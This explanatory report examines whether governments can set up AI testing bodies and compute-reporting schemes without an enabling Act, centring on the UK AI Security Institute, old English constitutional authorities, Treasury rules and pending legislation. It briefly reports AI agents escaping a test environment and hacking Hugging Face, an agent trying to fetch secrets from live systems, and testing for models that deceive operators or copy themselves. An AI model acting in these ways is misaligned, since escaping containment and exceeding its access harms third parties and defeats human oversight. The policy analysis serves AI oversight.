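# Whether governments can create AI oversight bodies and reporting schemes without enabling statute

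## The power to act, to spend and to compel

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and some have asked or ordered developers to report the largest models they train. Often they did so before their legislatures had passed an enabling statute, which is an Act that creates a body or scheme or gives the government power to create it. Whether a government can do without one depends partly on its constitution and partly on what it wants to do. Testing a model that a company has willingly handed over raises few legal difficulties in most countries, but ordering the company to hand it over raises many.

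### Evaluation bodies and reporting schemes

An AI evaluation body employs technical staff to test models, publish findings and advise ministers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which cannot compel anyone to cooperate, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers tasked it with evaluating models, doing basic safety research and helping companies, governments and academics exchange information voluntarily. Its planned tests included whether a model makes a cyberattack easier for someone with little skill, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself. The department said the institute would not act as a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions.

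Advice can go to the top of government, as it did when the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute told him that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

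A compute-reporting scheme is narrower. The government sets a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and asks or requires developers who exceed it to report that, sometimes with details of the computing cluster and the results of safety tests. A 2023 US presidential order, for instance, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Officials like compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. Governments can also use compute thresholds to determine who needs permission. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed turning AISI into a statutory regulator that would license developers and police models above set compute levels.

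### Hiring, funding and fining

Suppose a science minister wants to employ forty scientists for five years to test AI models, and to fine any company that does not answer their letters. Her plan raises three legal questions: whether the government may set up the team, whether it may pay for it, and whether it may force companies to comply.

Hiring the scientists is usually the easy part, because it falls under executive power, meaning whatever a government may do without a specific Act. In the UK that power has two main parts. The prerogative is the set of powers that belong only to the Crown and survive at common law (law built up through judges' decisions), such as defending the country and making treaties. Common-law powers let a minister do things that any person may do, such as hiring staff, signing contracts and publishing reports. The minister can therefore recruit forty scientists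 without the prerogative, just as a university can, and doing so doesn't change anyone else's rights or duties.

Paying them for five years is harder because the money comes from an appropriation, the legislature's grant of funds to the government for stated purposes, which usually lasts one year. The minister can start recruiting with this year's money, but later years depend on future votes. A finance ministry may also insist on a specific Act before a department takes on a lasting new activity. A body's budget matters as much as its legal status for what it can achieve. The US equivalent of AISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

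The scientists and the money would not give the minister the power to fine a company. Her letter is a request, which the company may leave unanswered. Fining it for not answering would impose a new duty on it and take its property for breaching that duty, so the minister needs a law. Parliament could require developers to report large training runs and leave the minister to set the threshold in regulations. Such regulations are delegated legislation, which binds as an Act does, but only within the limits of the power that the parent Act grants. Delegation suits compute thresholds because a figure that covers a handful of developers one year may cover dozens a few years later. Without a parent Act, the minister has no delegated power to use. She might look for an older Act, passed for another purpose, whose wording is broad enough to cover AI.

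A company that thinks she has overstepped can ask for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public authority had the power it claimed and used it lawfully and fairly, but not whether the policy was wise. This check works only if somebody sues, and a developer that wants government contracts or export licences may comply with a demand it could have defeated in court.

### Three old English authorities

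The rule that a government cannot create duties or take property without legal authority rests mainly on three English sources from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, which courts in several countries still cite.

The earliest is the Case of Proclamations of 1610. King James I had issued proclamations banning new building in and around London and the making of starch from wheat. *Defining the Prerogative* (Falcon Chambers, 2020) describes both bans as probably sensible, because London was overcrowded and prone to fire, and starch for collars and ruffs used up grain that could have gone into bread. The House of Commons nevertheless petitioned against them as contrary to law. That September, the King's ministers summoned Edward Coke, Chief Justice of the Common Pleas, and pressed him to uphold the King's power even if he could find no precedent for it. Coke asked for time to consult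 other judges, and he and three colleagues then resolved that the King could not create a new offence by proclamation and had no prerogative except what the law of the land allowed him.

That answer did not depend on the merits of the bans. The same objection would apply if a minister announced that it was an offence to train a large model without telling the government, however good her reasons.

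The case has a thin basis as a precedent. Falcon Chambers points out that there was no hearing or opposing argument, and that the record is Coke's own note, printed 47 years later. Coke claimed that proclamations imposing fines and imprisonment stopped after the resolution. The legal historian Maitland disputed this, saying the King kept issuing proclamations and the Privy Council enforced them. The case's authority today comes from the judges who have since relied on it, including the UK Supreme Court, which cited it in 2019 when it ruled on the Prime Minister's advice to suspend Parliament. A later judgment from Trinidad and Tobago, which vLex lists under Proclamations, treats it as well established that courts may inquire into whether a claimed prerogative exists and how far it extends.

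Parliament put related limits into statute after the Revolution of 1688, when James II lost the throne. The Bill of Rights, which received royal assent on 16 December 1689 but is dated 1688 in the official statute book, declared it illegal for the Crown to suspend laws, or to raise money by prerogative, without Parliament's consent. It also declared illegal the dispensing with laws (exempting particular people from them) as the Crown had recently used it. A minister therefore cannot fund an AI testing institute by imposing a levy on developers on her own authority, or excuse a laboratory from data protection law in return for early access to its models. The clause on raising money also became part of the background to American law, and The Founders' Constitution's *Article 1, Section 7, Clause 1* (2000) prints it as the opening document on the revenue clause of the US Constitution.

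A less familiar clause of the Bill of Rights condemns the commission under the Great Seal that James II used to set up a Court of Commissioners for Ecclesiastical Causes, along with "all other Commissions and Courts of like nature". An institute that tests software by agreement is very different from such a court, but the closer a new body comes to judging and punishing, the riskier it is to create it by a minister's decision alone.

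*Entick v Carrington* (1765) arose from the search of a writer's house. In November 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, signed a warrant to arrest John Entick, who wrote for a weekly paper that attacked the government, and to seize his books and papers. Four royal messengers spent four hours in Entick's house, searched it and took papers away. Entick sued them for trespass. The jury assessed his damages at £300 and left the law to the judges. According to the law report on BAILII, *Entick v Carrington & Ors*, the messengers argued that secretaries of state had issued such warrants ever since the Revolution. The court, under Chief Justice Camden, found no law that authorised the warrant and held that long use could not supply one. The judges answered the argument that seizing a libel before publication was better for the public by saying that the legislature could make such seizures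 lawful if it agreed.

Lawyers often quote a stricter line from the case: "If it is law, it will be found in our books." Some judges have taken it to mean that a government has only the powers that the law expressly gives it, which would make the legality of any institute without a statute doubtful. The line comes from a report that Francis Hargrave published in 1781, and Camden may never have spoken it. *A New Report of Entick v. Carrington (1765)* (Arvind and Burset, 2022) reproduces a manuscript report based on notes that the barrister Edward Moore took in court. The line is missing from that report, which Arvind and Burset consider more reliable than Hargrave's. A second manuscript, in Lincoln's Inn library, has a substantially similar text.

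In Moore's version, Camden reasoned by degree. The secretary of state claimed such an extensive power that the legal authority for it had to be equally clear. Arvind and Burset conclude that this reasoning does not rule out more modest implied powers. Endicott's *Was Entick v Carrington a Landmark?* had already defended a similar view, that law limits public authorities but does not specify all their powers. Entick wins on every version of the report, but the difference between versions matters for milder AI oversight powers. If the authority required depends on the extent of the power, a body that only asks for access needs little legal support, while one that demands a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or entry to a data centre needs clear words in an Act.

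### How different constitutions frame the problem

The UK has no codified constitution listing what ministers may do, so they can start a good deal on their own authority, provided they change nobody's legal rights or duties. Because the UK has a parliamentary system, ministers also usually command a majority in the House of Commons. When they act without a statute, the reason is more often a lack of time or competing priorities than an inability to pass one.

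In the United States, a presidential order must rest on the Constitution or an Act of Congress, and money may leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The President does not control Congress, which may be led by the other party or too divided to act, so presidents have a strong incentive to search existing Acts for wording that fits a new problem.

Germany, France and South Korea have codified constitutions that reserve certain matters to statute, so lawyers there start with the subject of the measure. If it restricts a basic right or falls within an area that the constitution assigns to parliament, the government needs an Act, however urgent the matter. A reporting duty backed by penalties is likely to need one, but an advisory institute may well not.

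The European Union has only the powers its member states have conferred on it in the treaties, so it has no equivalent of the Crown's inherited powers. The European Commission can organise its own staff and departments, but it needs legislation based on a treaty article to bind companies, and it normally needs a prior legal act, known as a basic act, to spend budgeted money on an EU action.

### Acting before legislation

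Speed is the most obvious argument for acting without a statute. A minister can begin recruiting within weeks, while a bill on a contested technology can take years, and models change a great deal in that time. Supporters also argue that a state needs expertise before law can do any good. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as the UK's AI minister, drew this lesson from the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The remedy, in 1833, was an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. The example supports the need for expertise, but it is a poor precedent for acting without legislation, because the Factory Act 1833 created the inspectors and gave them power to enter the mills.

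A better argument is that a few years of voluntary testing can show lawmakers what information is worth demanding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reasoned in 2023 that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better than they then did, and that outsiders had no means of verifying the tests that companies ran on their own models. Australia may turn out to be an example of this learning. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 the government, which already had an AI safety institute, announced that it would introduce mandatory requirements for frontier developers and proposed a regulator to enforce them. Those plans are not yet law.

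Critics argue that people and companies should owe duties only where an elected legislature has debated and approved them, and that a vote on a department's annual budget is a weak substitute for that debate. They also doubt that informal arrangements last, because a new minister can close a body that a predecessor created by decision, and a developer can withdraw its cooperation just as freely. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI highly effective but regard its operating model as under threat, because its access to unreleased models depends on the companies' goodwill.

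Early action can also reduce the pressure on a government to legislate. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted in 2026 that the AI bill many had expected from the Labour government had not appeared, nearly three years after the institute opened. Ministers promised further safeguards that October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

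Companies have most reason to object that a reporting scheme without a statute leaves their duties unclear and gives them little protection from arbitrary demands. An Act can state what a developer must disclose, who may see it, how officials must guard trade secrets and where to appeal. A letter from a ministry settles none of these points, so officials may ask one company for far more than they ask of its rival, or hint that a contract depends on the reply.

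These objections have little force against hiring scientists and testing models by agreement, but they are strong against fines and compulsory access, where the old authorities also support them. The harder cases lie in between, where a voluntary arrangement runs for years and the public comes to depend on it. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. They listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework.

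## The UK AI Security Institute and its lack of compulsory powers

Ministers created the AI Security Institute (AISI) in stages, and Parliament has never passed an Act to establish it. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, and in June it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle said its work would stay the same, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*.

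The institute has since changed departments. In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI from the start. Responsibility for AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector passed to the Cabinet Office under plans set out in *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet the government published that month. By September a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering press questions about the institute's testing, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* shows.

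A body is harder to move when Parliament has created it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, is a corporation created by a 2022 Act that stops ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. AISI has no such protection, but it did not have to wait for a bill, and its staff were testing models within months of the taskforce's launch.

### Common-law powers and the Ram memorandum

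In law, AISI is a group of civil servants with no legal personality. It cannot sign a contract or go to court in its own name, so ministers and officials do so on behalf of the Crown. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gave the Minister for the Civil Service, a title the Prime Minister holds, a statutory power to manage civil servants. Ministers can rely on common-law powers for most of the work AISI's scientists do, since any laboratory may test a model with its owner's consent.

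Civil servants long traced this reasoning to a memorandum of November 1945 by Sir Granville Ram, who as First Parliamentary Counsel was the government's chief drafter of bills. Ram argued that a corporation created by an Act has only the powers that the Act gives it, whereas a minister acts for the Crown, which existed before any statute, and may therefore do whatever the Crown may do unless a statute prevents it. On this view, ARIA has only the powers in the 2022 Act, while the minister responsible for AISI need only check that no Act forbids what the institute is doing.

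The government did not publish the memorandum until 2003, and officials were by then speaking of a "Ram doctrine". In 2013 the House of Lords Constitution Committee objected that the phrase misdescribed the law and asked the government to stop using it. Ram's memorandum was a short piece of advice that no court had endorsed as a complete statement of ministers' powers. It also leaves out the limits that human rights law and judicial review place on ministers' actions.

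Judges accept that common-law powers exist but disagree about how far they reach. In 2000, the Court of Appeal held that the health secretary needed no statute to keep a list of people thought unsuitable to work with children, since any person may keep a list and share it. It held this even though an entry could end someone's career. Parliament had by then passed an Act to give such a list a statutory basis.

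*Shrewsbury and Atcham* (2008) made the disagreement explicit. The government wanted to replace some two-tier local councils with single authorities. It invited proposals in October 2006 and began assessing them before Parliament had passed the Act that would allow the change. Two borough councils facing abolition argued that ministers had no power to start early. The Court of Appeal rejected the challenge, but two of its judges described the power differently. Lord Justice Carnwath doubted that the Crown could be compared to a private individual, and thought ministers could use such powers only for the public benefit and for identifiably governmental purposes. Lord Justice Richards saw no need for that extra limit. He thought ministers had the ordinary capacities of a legal person, subject to public law and to other people's rights.

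The Supreme Court left the argument unsettled in *New London College* (2013). The Home Office required colleges to hold a sponsor's licence to teach students from outside Europe, and had set the conditions in guidance it had not laid before Parliament. The court upheld the licensing system, and Lord Sumption found that the Immigration Act 1971 implied the necessary power. He observed that comparing the government with a private person suits managerial acts such as hiring staff and making contracts, but questioned whether it suits acts of government. Carnwath, by then on the Supreme Court, was again reluctant to extend the common-law power. Sumption also said that the Home Secretary could not, among other things, coerce people or infringe their legal rights without specific statutory authority.

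AISI's present work is lawful on either view. Testing models by agreement is managerial enough for Sumption's comparison, and protecting the public from dangerous software is an identifiably governmental purpose even on Carnwath's stricter test. The dispute would matter more if ministers began using the institute's findings to put pressure on developers. For example, the Cabinet Office could publish a list of developers that had refused access and tell every department not to buy from them. Richards's reasoning would support this, because any customer may choose its suppliers and explain the choice. A judge who shared Carnwath's doubts might see it as a licensing system for a large part of the software market, created without legislation. A demand for compute reports backed by a penalty would be unlawful on every view because it is coercive.

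### Three limits on ministers

Where Parliament has legislated on a subject, ministers must follow the Act even if an older prerogative power would suit them better. In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London. The Defence Act 1842 provided for compensation when the state took property for defence, but the government claimed to have acted under the prerogative, which it said involved no duty to pay. The House of Lords held in 1920 that the government could not avoid the Act's conditions, because the prerogative is suspended while a statute covers the same matter. If Parliament were to let officials demand information about AI incidents subject to safeguards and appeals, ministers could not cite national defence to demand the same information without those protections.

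An Act can restrict ministers even before it comes into force. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 contained a scheme to compensate victims of violent crime and let the Home Secretary choose when it would start. Michael Howard, as Home Secretary, announced that he would not start it and introduced a cheaper scheme under the prerogative instead. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995), the House of Lords ruled against him by three votes to two. He could decide when to bring the statutory scheme into force, but he could not defeat the purpose of that power by setting up a rival scheme while the statutory one remained on the statute book. The ruling does not apply to election promises or unpassed bills, so it did not oblige Labour to legislate for AISI. It would matter if Parliament created an AI regulator by Act and a later minister ran a weaker, voluntary arrangement instead of bringing those sections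 into force.

Ministers also cannot claim new prerogatives. In *BBC v Johns*, decided in 1964, the BBC argued that broadcasting was a Crown monopoly and that it therefore shared the Crown's exemption from income tax. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Lord Justice Diplock remarked that it was "350 years and a civil war too late" for courts to broaden the prerogative. Courts do let ministers apply an old prerogative to new equipment. In a 1988 case, the Court of Appeal accepted that the Home Secretary could supply police forces with plastic bullets and CS gas under a prerogative of keeping the peace. A minister who wanted to treat the supervision of AI training as part of defending the realm would have to show that the existing power already covers demanding records from private companies in peacetime. That would be hard to show after *Entick v Carrington*, in which the court rejected ministers'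 claim that they needed to see private papers.

### Whether older Acts could compel compute reports

Parliament has given officials many powers to demand information, but courts require officials to use each power for the purposes of the Act that contains it. The House of Lords established this principle in *Padfield* (1968).

The Statistics of Trade Act 1947, which the Office for National Statistics uses to make businesses answer surveys, seems the most promising statute at first sight, but it covers only certain topics. Section 1 allows the collection of information needed for "the appreciation of economic trends", for a statistical service to industry and for "the discharge by government departments of their functions". A minister could argue that the last phrase covers AI testing, which is now a function of a government department. But businesses have to supply information only on the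 topics listed in a schedule, which include staff, output, costs, plant and the power the business uses or generates. Officials could probably require a British data-centre operator to report its spending on equipment and its electricity consumption. They could not require it to report how many operations a particular model's training took, or what the model's safety tests found, because neither subject is on the list.

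The Act also has weak sanctions and limited geographical reach. The maximum fine for ignoring a notice is £2,500, which is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of pounds on a training run. Most such runs take place abroad. In *KBR* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a general power to demand documents from an American company with no business of its own in the UK, because Parliament had not clearly extended the power overseas. A court would probably read the 1947 statistics Act the same way.

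The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is newer and carries heavier penalties. It lets ministers examine and block takeovers that threaten national security. The *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigned the Investment Security Unit to the business department, and Penketh writes in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that the unit administers the Act. Section 19 lets a minister require information from any person, and it applies to some companies abroad. But the demand must be "proportionate to the use to which the information is to be put" in carrying out ministers' functions under that Act.

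Those functions concern acquisitions. Under section 1, ministers may call in a deal when they reasonably suspect that a "trigger event" has happened or is being planned and that it may put national security at risk. A trigger event is, roughly, someone gaining control of a company or an asset. Assets include ideas, information and techniques of economic value, so selling or licensing a model's weights could qualify. A developer that trains a new model on its own computers does not gain control of anything that belonged to someone else. Without an actual or planned trigger event, the information would serve none of the ministers' functions, so a routine demand for training figures would fail. But if a foreign buyer sought control of a British AI laboratory, ministers could ask about its training runs while reviewing the deal, and perhaps make continued reporting a condition of approval.

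Other existing powers have similar limits. The Information Commissioner's Office can compel companies to answer questions about how they handle personal data, and it told Reuters in August 2026 that it was monitoring hacking incidents involving AI agents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. It could ask a developer which personal data went into a model, but the amount of computation used in training is rarely relevant to data protection. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. However, they require an actual or imminent emergency and a need that existing law cannot safely meet, and they lapse after thirty days. Ministers could use them to investigate an AI system that was disabling hospitals, but not to run a permanent register of large training runs.

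Ministers' plans suggest they see a gap too. Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in September 2026 ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

### The promise of a statutory footing

Labour had planned to fill much of this gap with legislation. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative programme, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not name a bill. In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. ControlAI read the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of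 AI policy published in January 2025, as a promise to give AISI statutory status.

By the autumn of 2025 ministers were instead emphasising the role of existing regulators. In a written answer on AI safety on 17 September, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, said the government believed that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by existing regulators with expertise in their own fields. This is compatible with a special law for a handful of frontier developers, since "most" leaves room for exceptions, but Narayan gave no indication of when one might come.

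The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill, but the government carried over its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). That bill later became the main vehicle for proposals on AI. In September, the backbench Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a more drastic bill, drafted by ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes it as a ban on artificial superintelligence, with monitoring of the "precursors" that could contribute to building it. This monitoring could include compute reporting, but private members' bills seldom become law without government support.

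### Early access, its loss and its return

Without a statute, AISI has relied on voluntary agreements to obtain models before release. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-release testing. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, since companies had agreed to such testing at the Bletchley summit. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the MPs also worried that AISI might struggle to get models in future without powers of compulsion, and asked it to publish which models it had tested and whether it had requested changes. The government later signed memoranda of understanding that were not legally binding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July.

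AISI's access then improved a good deal. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Computer Weekly reported that Narayan said at the time that AISI staff worked directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models came into wide use. In August 2026 he told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. This was a considerable achievement, because AISI could not compel developers to give it access.

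The first setback came within a month, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro noted that the company had submitted the model to similar American organisations. AISI had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that according to Anthropic no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time.

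The reason for a wider interruption emerged later that month, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, while the US was building its own framework for early access. It covered the models that the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. A senior American official defended the request by noting that the companies were American, and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

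Testing had resumed by 12 October, when Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts of the earlier pause differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US, but according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. Narayan was confident that access would continue, but conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

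A British Act giving AISI statutory powers might not have prevented the episode. The companies were following a request from their own government, and a British official cannot easily enforce a demand for model weights held on servers in California. An Act could give the UK a different kind of leverage by forbidding companies to offer a model to British customers until AISI had tested it, but those customers might then wait longer for new models or never get them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. A statute would have been more useful where a company simply preferred not to cooperate, as some apparently did in 2024.

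### *Guardrails for growth* and the case for waiting

The summer's incidents put more pressure on ministers than the loss of access did. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements applied to such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In the letter, the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked for a reply within two weeks.

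The business committee's November report, *Guardrails for growth*, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit a model's release and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Its powers would apply during development as well as after release. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they set different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

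The other gaps the committee identified include no duty to report incidents and near misses, poor protection for whistleblowers, and no safeguards for models that nobody can recall once copies have spread. Under its plan, ministers rather than scientists would decide how much risk society should bear and answer to Parliament for the limits they set. AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

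ControlAI wants AISI itself to become the regulator, and Lord Tarassenko has tabled three amendments on statutory powers for the institute, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, prefers a single independent body with power to set codes of practice and impose sanctions across the whole AI supply chain. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator has a practical advantage, because AISI depends on candour and engineers may tell it about a worrying test result more readily if it cannot fine their employer. The drawback is that the new regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists or rely on AISI for technical judgment.

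Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Narayan told Reuters in August that their priority was public safety and that they would consider regulation if it became the better way to protect the public. Until then, the government preferred to regulate AI by use, through bodies such as Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority, and argued that this leaves room for innovation, IBTimes UK reported. The arrangement also seemed to be working, since AISI was seeing nearly every important model, but that argument weakened somewhat in September. By 12 October Narayan was promising to legislate "wherever necessary", ITPro reported.

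Burnham has since put international agreement at the centre of the policy. He told the Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November that he wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit the UK will host in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards he proposed, including a requirement for developers to disclose risks and report incidents, and independent assessment of how they manage those risks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Seeking agreement abroad makes sense because the leading models come from companies outside British control. It is less clear why a domestic reporting duty should wait for that agreement, since it would not require any other country's consent. The business committee urged ministers to pursue an international convention without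 delaying safeguards at home.

### Incident reporting in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The closest the government has come to a compulsory power is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it did not design for AI. The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, to protect their computer systems, and would extend them to more technology suppliers, including data centres. Regulated companies would have to send an initial notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces an answer Narayan gave in March, when asked whether the reporting criteria would catch new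 kinds of failure in autonomous AI systems. Narayan replied that the bill would make essential services report more forms of harmful cyber incident.

These duties fall on the organisation that suffers or handles the incident. If an AI agent broke into a power company's network, the power company would have to report it. The agent's developer would have no equivalent duty just because it had built the model. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute feared this gap would remain even after ministers strengthened the bill, and in October ITPro quoted her warning that AI incident reporting might apply only to the "victims".

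On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government presented it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation. *Cyber security*, Miller's opinion piece for LBC, explains that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, considers the clause too narrow. One of the company's own agents tried and failed to fetch secrets from its live systems. Because no incident followed, reporting that near miss would be voluntary under the bill. When Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

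Smith considers the same clause far too broad. If an energy company or data centre relies on a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come within the bill's scope. Ministers might then be able to inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith also objected that the government had introduced such a power at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it. The clause could be both too narrow and too broad, because it could cover few kinds of incident but many companies. Its scope will depend largely on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

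Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not amount to a compute-reporting scheme because, as Miller describes it, it is triggered by an incident involving an AI agent, not by the size of a training run. The clause was also not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

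## UK Treasury rules on spending before legislation

Ministers can use common-law powers to employ AISI's scientists and test models by agreement, but a department needs Parliament's annual grant and the Treasury's consent to pay for this work. The Treasury has a long-standing rule against funding a lasting new activity without a specific Act. *Managing Public Money* (HM Treasury, 2025), the handbook for central government spending, sets out the rule and its exceptions. A new edition (HM Treasury, 2026) replaced it in April 2026. The official list of changes (govdiff, 2026) contains only new guidance on "novel, contentious and repercussive" spending and a corrected table heading, so the 2025 wording on new activities should still be in force.

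### How a department gets permission to spend

A department must meet five requirements before it spends. The first is budget cover, a share of the multi-year plans that ministers agree at a spending review. The 2025 review gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The money came from a £2 billion allocation for AI, which Highways Magazine reported as running from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread over those four years, the institute's share would average £60 million a year. At this stage only ministers have agreed to the spending, and Parliament has not yet voted any money.

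Each year, the department asks the Commons for money in a document called an Estimate. The Estimate divides the request into headings and includes an "ambit", a description of the purposes the money may serve. Parliament gives the Estimates legal force by passing a Supply and Appropriation Act, usually in July. Because the financial year begins in April, Parliament also votes an advance beforehand, normally 45% of the amounts already voted for the current year. According to HM Treasury's *Vote on Account 2026-27*, the advance is for existing services, meaning those that Parliament approved before 31 March.

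The headings can be very broad. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* puts AI under the same heading as broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. That heading came to £108.4 million of day-to-day spending and £238.3 million of capital, with no separate figure for AISI. MPs therefore had no AISI line to approve or question, and the Commons passes Supply and Appropriation bills without debate. Departments need to take more care with the ambit. When responsibility for the government's own cyber security moved to the department in June 2025, officials added a sentence to the ambit to cover it. The Cabinet Office, which has since taken over AISI, needs an ambit wide enough to cover testing AI models.

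The department must also have the Treasury's consent. The Treasury lets each department approve spending up to a set limit, which applies to a project's whole-life cost. In *Office for Value for Money*, the Treasury promised higher limits for most departments from 2026-27. But it never delegates consent for anything novel, contentious or likely to cause costs elsewhere in the public sector, whatever the amount. A government laboratory for testing frontier models would ordinarily have counted as novel in 2023, so it probably needed express approval.

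The activity itself also needs a legal basis. Parliament usually provides one by passing an Act that sets out in some detail how a service should work. HM Treasury does not normally accept a Royal Charter (a document by which the monarch creates a corporation) as a substitute, because it deprives Parliament of the chance to control what the body does. Ministers who wanted an AI regulator quickly could not expect the Treasury to fund one created by charter.

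The last check falls to the accounting officer, usually the department's most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for its money. Spending has to meet four standards:

- Regularity means that the spending complies with the law, Parliament's grant and the Treasury's rules.
- Propriety means that it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations.
- Value for money means that it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing, for the public finances as a whole.
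- Feasibility means that the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time.

Regularity is the standard most relevant to AISI because it covers whether the institute's spending has enough authority from Parliament. An AI testing programme could fail this standard even if it were excellent value for money.

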